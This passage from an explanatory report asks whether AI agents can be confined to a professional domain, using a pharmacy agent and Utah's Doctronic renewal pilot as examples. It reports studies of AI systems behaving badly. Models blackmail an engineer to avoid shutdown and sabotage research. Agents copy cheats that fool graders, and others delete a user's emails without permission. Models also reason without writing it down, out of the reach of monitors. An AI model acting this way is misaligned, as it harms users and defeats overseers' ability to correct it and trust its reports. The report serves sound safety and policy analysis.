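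This conflicts with Nadaf's finding that code shares a common structure with other subjects. The two studies used different models, and Nadaf extracted directions from the model before any bad training, while Li's team extracted them from the models after it. Both could therefore be right about what they measured. Neither study has settled whether "misaligned persona" is a good explanation.

If Li's team is right, bad data doesn't always make a model bad at everything, but that does little to support scoping permissions by domain. Medicine and finance have separate professions and regulators, yet questions about a dose and a pension are both requests for advice. A fault tied to the format of the request would easily spread from one field to the other, and might not affect a medical task that looks like programming.

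Betley and colleagues also found that format mattered. The models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to write them as code. The clinic's agent fills in structured forms for the insurer, so a tester who only chats with it about blood pressure could miss a fault that appears in the forms.

A fault may also be harder to repair than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned into misalignment and then seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few good examples. Much of this effect was an artefact of the difference in response length between the two sets of examples. When the lengths were similar, further training could switch the models between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. A developer who reports that a brief correction fixed an agent should therefore show that the fix survives further training.

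### Models that nobody damaged

Researchers deliberately damaged the models in all of these experiments. The results show what could happen if a vendor's training data were bad, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how often ordinary agents have a harmful disposition.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some evidence about models without such training. It discusses security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Besides these security lapses, Anthropic blames two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither problem is specific to computer security, and an agent trying to get a claim paid could have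 both.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Case studies can't establish how common such behaviour is, or whether the four cases share an underlying fault. But they suggest that a regulator overseeing AI in pharmacy may be wrong to wait for misconduct specific to pharmacy.

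### Does good behaviour spread too?

Even if the effects of bad training spread across domains, those of good training may not, so an agent taught to behave well in one domain can't necessarily be trusted in others. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted overwhelmingly of chat. That training had been enough for models used only for chat, but it didn't carry over to agents with tools.

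The team tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
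| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the AI in those examples has no tools and no dilemma of its own, and only talks a person through a hard choice. This training used a small fraction of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than later models.

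The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate rose to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

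So good behaviour can spread, but it took careful design. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's team don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

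Published dilemmas would make a poor licensing test, just as a published pharmacy examination would, because developers could train their agents to pass without making them any more trustworthy with insurance claims. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning is also a weaker safeguard than it used to be. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

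### Cheating that agents pick up from one another

A fault can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave released models programming problems in which one automated test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade it to write code just to pass.

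Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. Catching cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

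Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a new task. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a different problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close enough to 32 percent that the difference could be chance. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

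These experiments show that a test of a lone agent can miss a fault that appears in a team. The model's weights never changed, so retesting the model would not have revealed the fault either. Behavior still depended heavily on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, so the experiments don't show that cheating spreads from one profession to another.

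The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an account of a similar incident in a Google DeepMind research project. A hundred agents were working together on 71 problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37, and then one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

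Suppose the clinic's renewal agent shares a log with its billing agents. If a billing agent gets a claim accepted by choosing a diagnosis code that doesn't fit the patient, the other agents may copy the tactic. The renewal agent, which is licensed for pharmacy, could then pick up a fault from billing. Starting each task with an empty log would probably prevent much of the copying, but it would also discard useful experience.

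### The same mistake in every clinic

Suppose that 2 percent of pharmacists would miss a certain dangerous interaction between two drugs, and that each of 500 pharmacies sees one patient prescribed both. If the pharmacists err independently, about ten patients will get the dangerous combination, and the number will nearly always fall between 3 and 17. Now suppose that all 500 pharmacies use one model, which has a 2 percent chance of having this gap in its knowledge. The expected number of patients is still ten, but there is a 98 percent chance that none of them gets the combination and a 2 percent chance that all 500 do.

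Real copies of a model are not quite so uniform, because their answers include some randomness. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of the same model answer 50 forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.68 between their errors. If *N* forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only as much as

*N*ₑ = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

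independent ones. For ten copies this comes to about 1.4. Even a million copies would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.5. A market made up of ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent that one agent managed alone.

This matters when a clinic uses one AI system to check another. If each misses a fraction *p* of dangerous prescriptions, the fraction that gets past both is

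*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two systems each miss 5 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both would miss only 0.25 percent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.68, both would miss about 3.5 percent, 14 times as many, and the second system would catch fewer than a third of the first system's misses.

Buying the second system from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The problem may therefore get worse as models improve.

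There is good reason to discount these figures somewhat. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will seem to agree more than chance predicts if some questions are harder than others. On a test where half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and half are so hard that each model has an even chance, both score 75 percent. If all the questions were equally hard, two unrelated models with those scores would be expected to be both right or both wrong 62.5 percent of the time. On this test, unrelated models will be both right or both wrong 75 percent of the time.

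The effect is even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. Error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who knew nothing and always said 50 percent would have a correlation of 1. Kim's team avoids most of this problem by looking at which wrong answer the models chose. But if a test's official answer is wrong, this method would count models that agree on the right answer as sharing an error.

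Clinicians' errors aren't fully independent either, because clinicians learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. The Australian protocol for bladder infections, for example, led pharmacists to supply nearly everyone with the same antibiotic, despite resistance to it. But the study of veterans' emergency departments found large differences between physicians with the same licence, so a patient who gets poor care from one may well get better care from the next. To find out how much more uniform the models are, researchers would have to give several pharmacists and several models the same cases and compare which ones each got wrong.

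Kim and colleagues simulated how similarity among decision-makers affects people who apply to several of them. They had models rank applicants for a job and assumed that each firm would interview its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were surely poor candidates whom any careful recruiter would reject. But if one clinic's agent wrongly refuses a patient a renewal, the agents at other clinics could refuse it too.

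No single clinic has much reason to prevent this. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less consistent judges would. Each clinic acts sensibly in picking the most accurate model available, even if its neighbours pick the same one.

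An advantage of sharing a model is that the developer can correct every copy overnight once someone notices a defect, whereas a regulator who finds that 2 percent of pharmacists don't know about a drug interaction has to retrain them one by one. The harm then depends on how quickly someone notices. A pharmacist or a fixed table of maximum doses is more likely than another language model to catch the error, because their information doesn't come from the same kind of training.

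## Can an agent be held inside a domain?

A table of maximum doses is easy to enforce, because software only has to compare two numbers. Keeping an agent within pharmacy is harder, because something has to judge what each request is about. Developers can try to train the model to decline requests outside pharmacy, or try to limit its tools so that it has access only to what pharmacy needs. The third assumption behind domain scoping, that people and software can recognise and enforce the boundary, holds only if at least one of these methods works well.

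### Training a model to decline

The easiest method is a standing instruction to answer questions on one subject and refuse the rest. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models would refuse queries outside their assigned purpose, and even the strongest were far from reliable, although reminders in the prompt helped substantially.

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared the standing instruction with several kinds of training on small open models. Each model was given some requests to accept and others to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers to the first group and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the second. In preference training, it received both replies to every request and learned which was better. Another method left the model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier that reads the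 model's internal state and decides whether to refuse.

The fourth method, *circuit breakers*, changes the model's internal representation of a request. If *h*(*x*) is the representation of request *x* before training and *h*′(*x*) the one after it, training minimises

‖*h*(*x*) − *h*′(*x*)‖² for requests to accept, and max(0, cos(*h*(*x*), *h*′(*x*))) for requests to refuse.

The first term keeps the model's representations of permitted requests unchanged. The second changes its representations of requests outside the domain until they are at right angles to the originals, and the model can then no longer produce its normal answer.

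In one experiment, the team permitted six kinds of language work, such as summarising and judging a review's sentiment, and trained the model to refuse mathematics and programming. They then tested it on kinds of request in neither group.

| Method | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Outside requests refused, kinds used in training | Outside requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
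| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The last column matters most, because nobody can list every request that falls outside pharmacy. Supervised fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on the kinds of request it was trained to refuse, but worse than a plain instruction on new kinds. Yunis and colleagues found that more varied examples of what to refuse improved it a great deal. The probe caught most of the new kinds but also blocked almost a fifth of the permitted work.

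These are old, small models, and the results varied widely between tasks. The boundaries also separated types of task, such as summarising and arithmetic, which tend to differ in form. A question about a drug and a question about a lease can have the same form, so a boundary between professions is probably harder to learn.

### Proving that a model stays on topic

Training offers no guarantee about requests that nobody tried. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) try to provide one in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. They call a system domain-certified if they can put an upper limit on the probability that it gives a forbidden answer, whatever the user types.

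Their method, VALID, combines two models. A capable general model *L* proposes answers. A much smaller guide model *G*, trained only on text from the permitted domain, helps to screen them. *G* never sees the user's prompt, so it judges only how plausible the answer is as a piece of, say, medical writing. When *L* proposes an answer *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*, the system returns it only if

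log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) ÷ *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*,

where *k* sets how strict the screening is. Otherwise *L* tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. Any answer that passes must satisfy *L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), and the system has at most *T* chances to produce it. So if *M* is the combined system,

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

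The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, which is why the limit holds for every prompt, including a hostile one.

Suppose *L* gives every token a probability of 0.1 in two ten-token answers, one medical and one about tax. *G* gives each token of the medical answer 0.05 and each token of the tax answer 0.01. The log ratio per token is then 1 for the medical answer and about 3.3 for the tax answer, so with *k* = 2 the system accepts the first and rejects the second. With *T* = 1, no prompt can raise the probability of that tax answer above 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴. The limit for the medical answer is about 10⁻⁷, far above the 10⁻¹⁰ that *L* gave it, so the limit does not restrict that answer.

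Emde and colleagues tested this with medical questions as the allowed domain and general-knowledge questions as the forbidden one. The setting that best separated the two rejected 99 percent of outside answers and 1 percent of medical ones. To guarantee that no outside answer in their test set had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being produced, they had to reject 15 percent of medical answers. They also ran a medical benchmark, where a question counted as correct only if the model got it right and the screening let the correct answer through. The score was 73.4 percent without a guarantee, 66.7 percent with a limit of 1 in 100,000, and 47.7 percent with a limit of 1 in 10 billion.

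Wrong refusals add up over the course of an agent's job. If a job takes ten messages and the system wrongly blocks each with a probability of 15 percent, independently of the others, about 20 percent of jobs (0.85¹⁰) will run without interruption. If the probability is 1 percent, about 90 percent will.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, and tax advice can be worded in a great many ways. A million different answers, each with a probability just under 10⁻⁹, could together appear almost once in a thousand replies. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total probability, because nobody can list every forbidden answer.

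Ignoring the prompt also means the system can pass answers that don't fit the question. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot may properly say "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but the system might let through the same reply when someone asks how often to shower. The guide model also usually can't distinguish a true sentence from a similar false one. A clinic that used VALID could stop its agent from discussing tax, but an answer with the wrong dose would probably still read like medicine and pass.

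Later work has mostly certified properties other than staying within a domain. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates limits on how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt, and *C-SafeGen* (2026) limits the risk in a model's output, as measured by a safety classifier. Whether an answer is harmful doesn't determine whether it is on topic, so a regulator couldn't use either method to check that an agent stays within pharmacy.

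*DALM* (2026) comes closer by proposing a model that can choose only concepts belonging to the active domain. If the vocabulary is fixed, concepts from other domains can't enter. But this guarantee holds only if an earlier step picked the right domain, and picking it is most of the problem for a request on the border between pharmacy and law.

*Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) deals with systems that look up documents before they answer. The larger model tested drifted off topic in at most 10 percent of its answers, however many documents from other fields the search returned. An answer can stay on topic but still rely on the wrong source, as it would if the clinic's agent took a patient's dose from a veterinary manual. Contamination from other fields was 0.63 for a collection of scientific claims and 0.01 for a financial one. A regulator who set a limit on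 the average across fields could therefore approve a system that did badly in one of them.

### From a person's consent to a tool

Controls on access avoid the problem of judging what an answer is about. South and colleagues describe how a person's consent could reach the service that an agent wants to use. In the case of the clinic's renewal agent, it would work like this:

1. A nurse logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token that confirms who she is.
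2. She registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own identity token, which can list its properties and known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent presents these credentials to the pharmacy's ordering service along with its request.
5. The service verifies the signatures and the expiry date, checks that the request falls within the stated scope, and then carries it out or refuses.

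As with the spending limit on the travel-booking agent, the model's judgement plays no part in the fifth step.

Ibrahim and Li think tokens are too rigid for agents. A token's contents stay fixed once someone has issued it, and when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, each needs another token nested inside the last. They propose to look up every request in a live record of who has delegated what to whom. For a permission *r* on an object *o*, such as viewing a folder, the permitted agents are

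Agents(*o*, *r*) = InScope(*o*) ∩ Delegated(*o*, *r*).

InScope(*o*) is the set of agents with an active session in the part of the organisation that the object belongs to. Delegated(*o*, *r*) is the set of agents connected by a chain of valid delegations to a person who holds that permission. Besides having an expiry time, a delegation can limit the number of handovers or require approval from several people.

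In Ibrahim and Li's example, a developer's planning agent lets one agent read design documents and another change code. Hidden instructions in a document to publish the code may influence the agent that reads it, but that agent has no permission to publish anything. Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent can gain a permission through their system unless a person at the start of the chain already holds it. The proof assumes that the system checks every request. In a synthetic test with about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, so speed is not a major obstacle.

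### Why scopes name calendars and not professions

Access scopes typically combine a resource and a verb, such as "calendar, read". South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. Resources are mostly discrete, so an administrator can list and group them, and ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only. A task such as drafting a financial report is open-ended and hard to express as a set of operations. South and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on resource limits and supplementing them with task limits written in plain language. A profession is even vaguer than a task because it covers thousands of them.

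Ibrahim and Li built their system on the open-source software OpenFGA. Its documentation, *Authorization for Agents*, similarly recommends that administrators define permissions for outside services by tool and resource.

Permission to read the clinic's calendar is narrow, but it still crosses several domains, because the calendar holds patients' appointments, a meeting with the landlord's solicitor and the receptionist's holiday. The calendar service can check that a token allows reading, but it would have to interpret each entry to identify the ones that concern medicine.

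Some tools belong largely to one profession. A clinic can keep an agent from prescribing by withholding access to the prescribing system, and a law firm can keep one from filing lawsuits by withholding access to the court's filing service. For these acts, a domain boundary is as enforceable as any other. The boundary fails with general tools such as email, which an agent can use to give advice on any subject.

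An administrator could try to translate "pharmacy" into a list of resources. South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft such rules from a plain instruction and a person approve them. In their example, an agent may use one project's folders except the financial ones. Somebody can check that list in a minute, but the list for a whole profession would be far longer. South and colleagues also warn that people who face frequent approval requests start to grant them without checking them properly.

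### How often do agents exceed their instructions?

When no access control enforces a limit, the limit holds only if the agent respects it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. The paper opens with an example in which a woman asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages without her permission. She loses nothing important.

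The team collected 44 documented cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each task specifies an instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions go beyond the instruction. The team deliberately left those actions possible in the test environment. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't otherwise intervene. The team ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

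Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6 percent for the worst. More reasoning made no overall difference. Runs that finished the job were about as likely to exceed authorisation as runs in general, at 19.1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressure to overstep, so ordinary work should produce a lower rate. But they counted only the actions listed for each task and would have missed any other overstepping.

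The tasks cover ten domains, from 24 tasks in law to 38 in office work, but the team doesn't report a separate rate for each domain. Such rates would allow only a rough comparison anyway. Health care has 26 tasks, each run 24 times, so the margin of error on a rate of 19 percent would be about 3 points if every run were independent and about 15 points if all 24 runs of a task always had the same outcome.

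A smaller experiment suggests that the truth is probably somewhere in between. The team ran 30 tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations, and 24.3 percent of the task-combination pairs produced at least one violation. If violations occurred at random in 19 percent of runs, about 47 percent of pairs (1 − 0.81³) would have produced at least one. So the same agents tend to fail at the same tasks, which helps testers because repeatable failures are easier to find before deployment.

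A domain limit would have prevented few of these violations, because most happened within the agent's own domain. Deleting the woman's emails was office work, and a domain limit would not have saved the firewall logs in the cyber agencies' example for the same reason. When the team moved a case from one domain to another but kept the structure of the boundary, the agent was still recognisably doing more than somebody asked.

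The pressure that led agents to overstep was often mundane, such as a vague instruction or a forbidden shortcut that saved a few steps. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under such everyday pressure and in 17.6 percent when someone had planted malicious instructions. A developer who tests only against attackers will therefore miss many of the cases in which agents overstep.

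Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that did not. This may be because asking helps or because more cautious agents ask more. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after overstepping.

### Limits that the agent never reads

Some written limits fail because they are in the wrong file. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe their company's library of 163 "skills", sets of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to need them. They searched the instruction files for statements of what a skill should not be used for, checked the results by hand, and confirmed an explicit limit in only 10. The true number could be higher, because the search may have missed unusual wording.

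Many of the other skills cover tasks such as drawing charts, where a missing limit does little harm. But only five of the nine clinical and regulatory skills had a confirmed limit. The library's public description labels whole categories research-only, but an agent loads the instruction file and may never see that description.

The machine-readable permissions don't limit agents to a domain either. They specify resources and actions, and many programs that run agents ignore them. Of the 100 skills that declare any, 99 include permission to read files and 94 include permission to run commands. An organisation that relies on a domain limit should therefore check that the limit appears in the text the agent receives, and should also enforce it outside that text if a violation could hurt someone.

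### Which domain does a discharge plan belong to?

Even with perfect enforcement, somebody has to decide whether a request falls within the agent's domain. Realistic jobs often combine fields. Kassis and colleagues sorted their skills into 16 categories, such as genomics and statistics, and the median worked example in their documentation draws on four of them. Those categories are narrower than professions, and the examples are the library's own, so this doesn't show how often real work crosses a professional boundary, though many cases in hospitals do.

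Suppose a 74-year-old man who rents a second-floor flat is ready to leave hospital after breaking his hip. An agent drafts his discharge plan, which involves medicine, housing law and benefits law because it has to cover his painkillers and exercises, whether his landlord must let him fit a handrail, and whether his weeks in hospital affect his disability benefit.

A request can involve more than one domain. If an agent may act only in medicine, a further rule is needed to determine whether it may act on a request that involves both medicine and another domain.

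| Rule | What happens to the plan | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At least one domain is permitted: *D*(*q*) ∩ *P* ≠ ∅ | The agent writes all of it | Any legal question with a medical detail becomes permissible |
| The main domain is permitted | The agent writes all of it | Somebody has to decide which domain is the main one |
| Every domain is permitted: *D*(*q*) ⊆ *P* | The agent refuses | It would refuse much ordinary hospital work |

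The agent could instead write only the medical part and leave the rest to somebody else, but the parts depend on each other. If the landlord can refuse the handrail, the man may have to go to a rehabilitation unit first, which would change his exercises and follow-up appointments. A hospital could handle this with a delegation that needs approval from both a nurse and a housing adviser, though it would lose some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

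Nurses deal with such plans every day without a licence to practise law. A nurse can tell the man that he may be entitled to help with the handrail and give him a housing adviser's number. If she studied his lease and told him what to demand from the landlord, she could be practising law under a definition like New York's, which includes individual advice. Both conversations are about the handrail, so the legal boundary depends on what she does for him as well as on the subject.

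A filter that sorts by subject will struggle with that distinction. VALID's guide model, for instance, would receive two passages about leases and handrails without the question that prompted them. To teach a model the difference, a developer would need many pairs of examples on the same subject, one on each side of the line, and people qualified to label them.

A regulator could find out beforehand whether those people agree. Two reviewers would sort a few hundred real requests into "inside" and "outside" without consulting each other. If they agree on a share *p*ₒ of the requests and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, the usual measure of agreement is

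κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

Agreement on 85 percent of requests can overstate how reliably the reviewers classify them. If most requests are plainly inside the domain, chance alone might produce 70 percent agreement, and κ, which corrects for chance, would be only 0.5. The requests on which the reviewers disagreed would have no settled label, so a developer could neither train an agent to sort them correctly nor fairly blame it for getting them wrong.

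## How are licences for clinical AI being designed?

Utah's regulators have avoided most of these sorting problems by authorising named companies to do narrow tasks, such as renewing prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs. Proposals elsewhere would create a general licence for clinical AI, closer to the one a doctor holds.

### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Together with the agency that regulates a field, the office can set a state rule aside for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. Such a programme is known as a *regulatory sandbox*. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, and the renewal service opened to patients in January 2026. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence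 Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures despite its title. A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system matches the name and the drug, then checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions for anything more recent.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, and recent illnesses and tests.
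4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The system may not start a drug or change a dose. It may renew only the about 190 drugs on its list, which includes no controlled substances. Patients pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The agreement limits the action, the drugs and the degree of autonomy. It does not follow the boundaries between medical specialties, since the list includes asthma inhalers, antidepressants, glaucoma drops and contraceptives. Autonomy was to widen in three phases:

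| Phase | Patients, as first agreed | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The office has since changed the first threshold so that each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those are the groups, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, up from 250. The change is sensible, because 250 correct renewals of blood-pressure tablets are weak evidence that the AI will renew blood thinners correctly.

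### Does a doctor approve each renewal?

News reports have disagreed about whether doctors are involved when AI renews prescriptions in Utah. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state lets an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. But in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said that there were still "doctors in the loop".

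In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote in April that during phase one a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same rule for all the state's refill pilots. In phase two, the agreement allows the AI to send a renewal straight to the pharmacist. Reports of renewals without a doctor therefore describe the later phase.

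Few groups of medicines can have reached the threshold of 250 by the autumn. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah public radio station KUER, reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If only completed requests count towards the threshold, at most two groups could have reached it.

In the later phases, "approve" also has a looser meaning. Every refill carries a physician's name, but the physician may have approved it only by setting the protocol that the AI follows. The office maintains that a licensed clinician is still responsible and that clinicians' licensing standards are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. A harmed patient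 can still sue, but the threat of losing a licence is much weaker for such a clinician.

### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. A patient who skips this review may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

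The state refused the next day, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the concern about phase one, but not the board's objection to letting the AI decide alone later. The board only advises the licensing division, so it could not stop the pilot on its own.

Critics had also objected that the AI does not see a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this objection in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published on 6 May. A database of dispensed drugs can show that a woman collected her tablets, but not that her kidneys have started to fail. The office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

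The office nevertheless decided against making access to records compulsory. It cited one estimate that 22 percent of Utah's adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little review, and that Utah's pharmacists are already allowed to give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any decline.

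The office reasoned in part that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, and metformin, a diabetes drug that can be unsafe when the kidneys fail. The same memorandum includes thyroid tests, and kidney tests for patients on metformin, among its examples of what a full record would add.

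The office did propose tighter rules for the riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and pass the case to a physician if any answer was yes. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The office has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

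The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted the first clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

### What have the pilot's results shown?

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

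Results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. They therefore disagreed with the AI's decision to renew in about 6.5 percent of all cases (0.72 × 0.09). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that the system was generally too cautious.

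A 91 percent agreement rate can be weak evidence that an AI chooses well. If physicians would approve 91 percent of all requests, they would also agree with about 91 percent of the approvals from an AI that approved 72 percent of requests at random. Ruling this out requires knowing how often physicians agreed with the AI's refusals too, which is why Doctronic's agreement requires it to report both rates.

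Doctronic has since said publicly that its AI agrees with doctors 97 percent of the time and has caused no adverse events. With no adverse events in 600 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200 (3 ÷ 600) at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In phase one, a physician could also stop a bad renewal before it reached a patient, so a clean record reflects the AI and the physician together. The AI also passes its harder cases to doctors, which biases its record in the same way as that of the nurses who saw healthier patients.

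### From refills to first prescriptions

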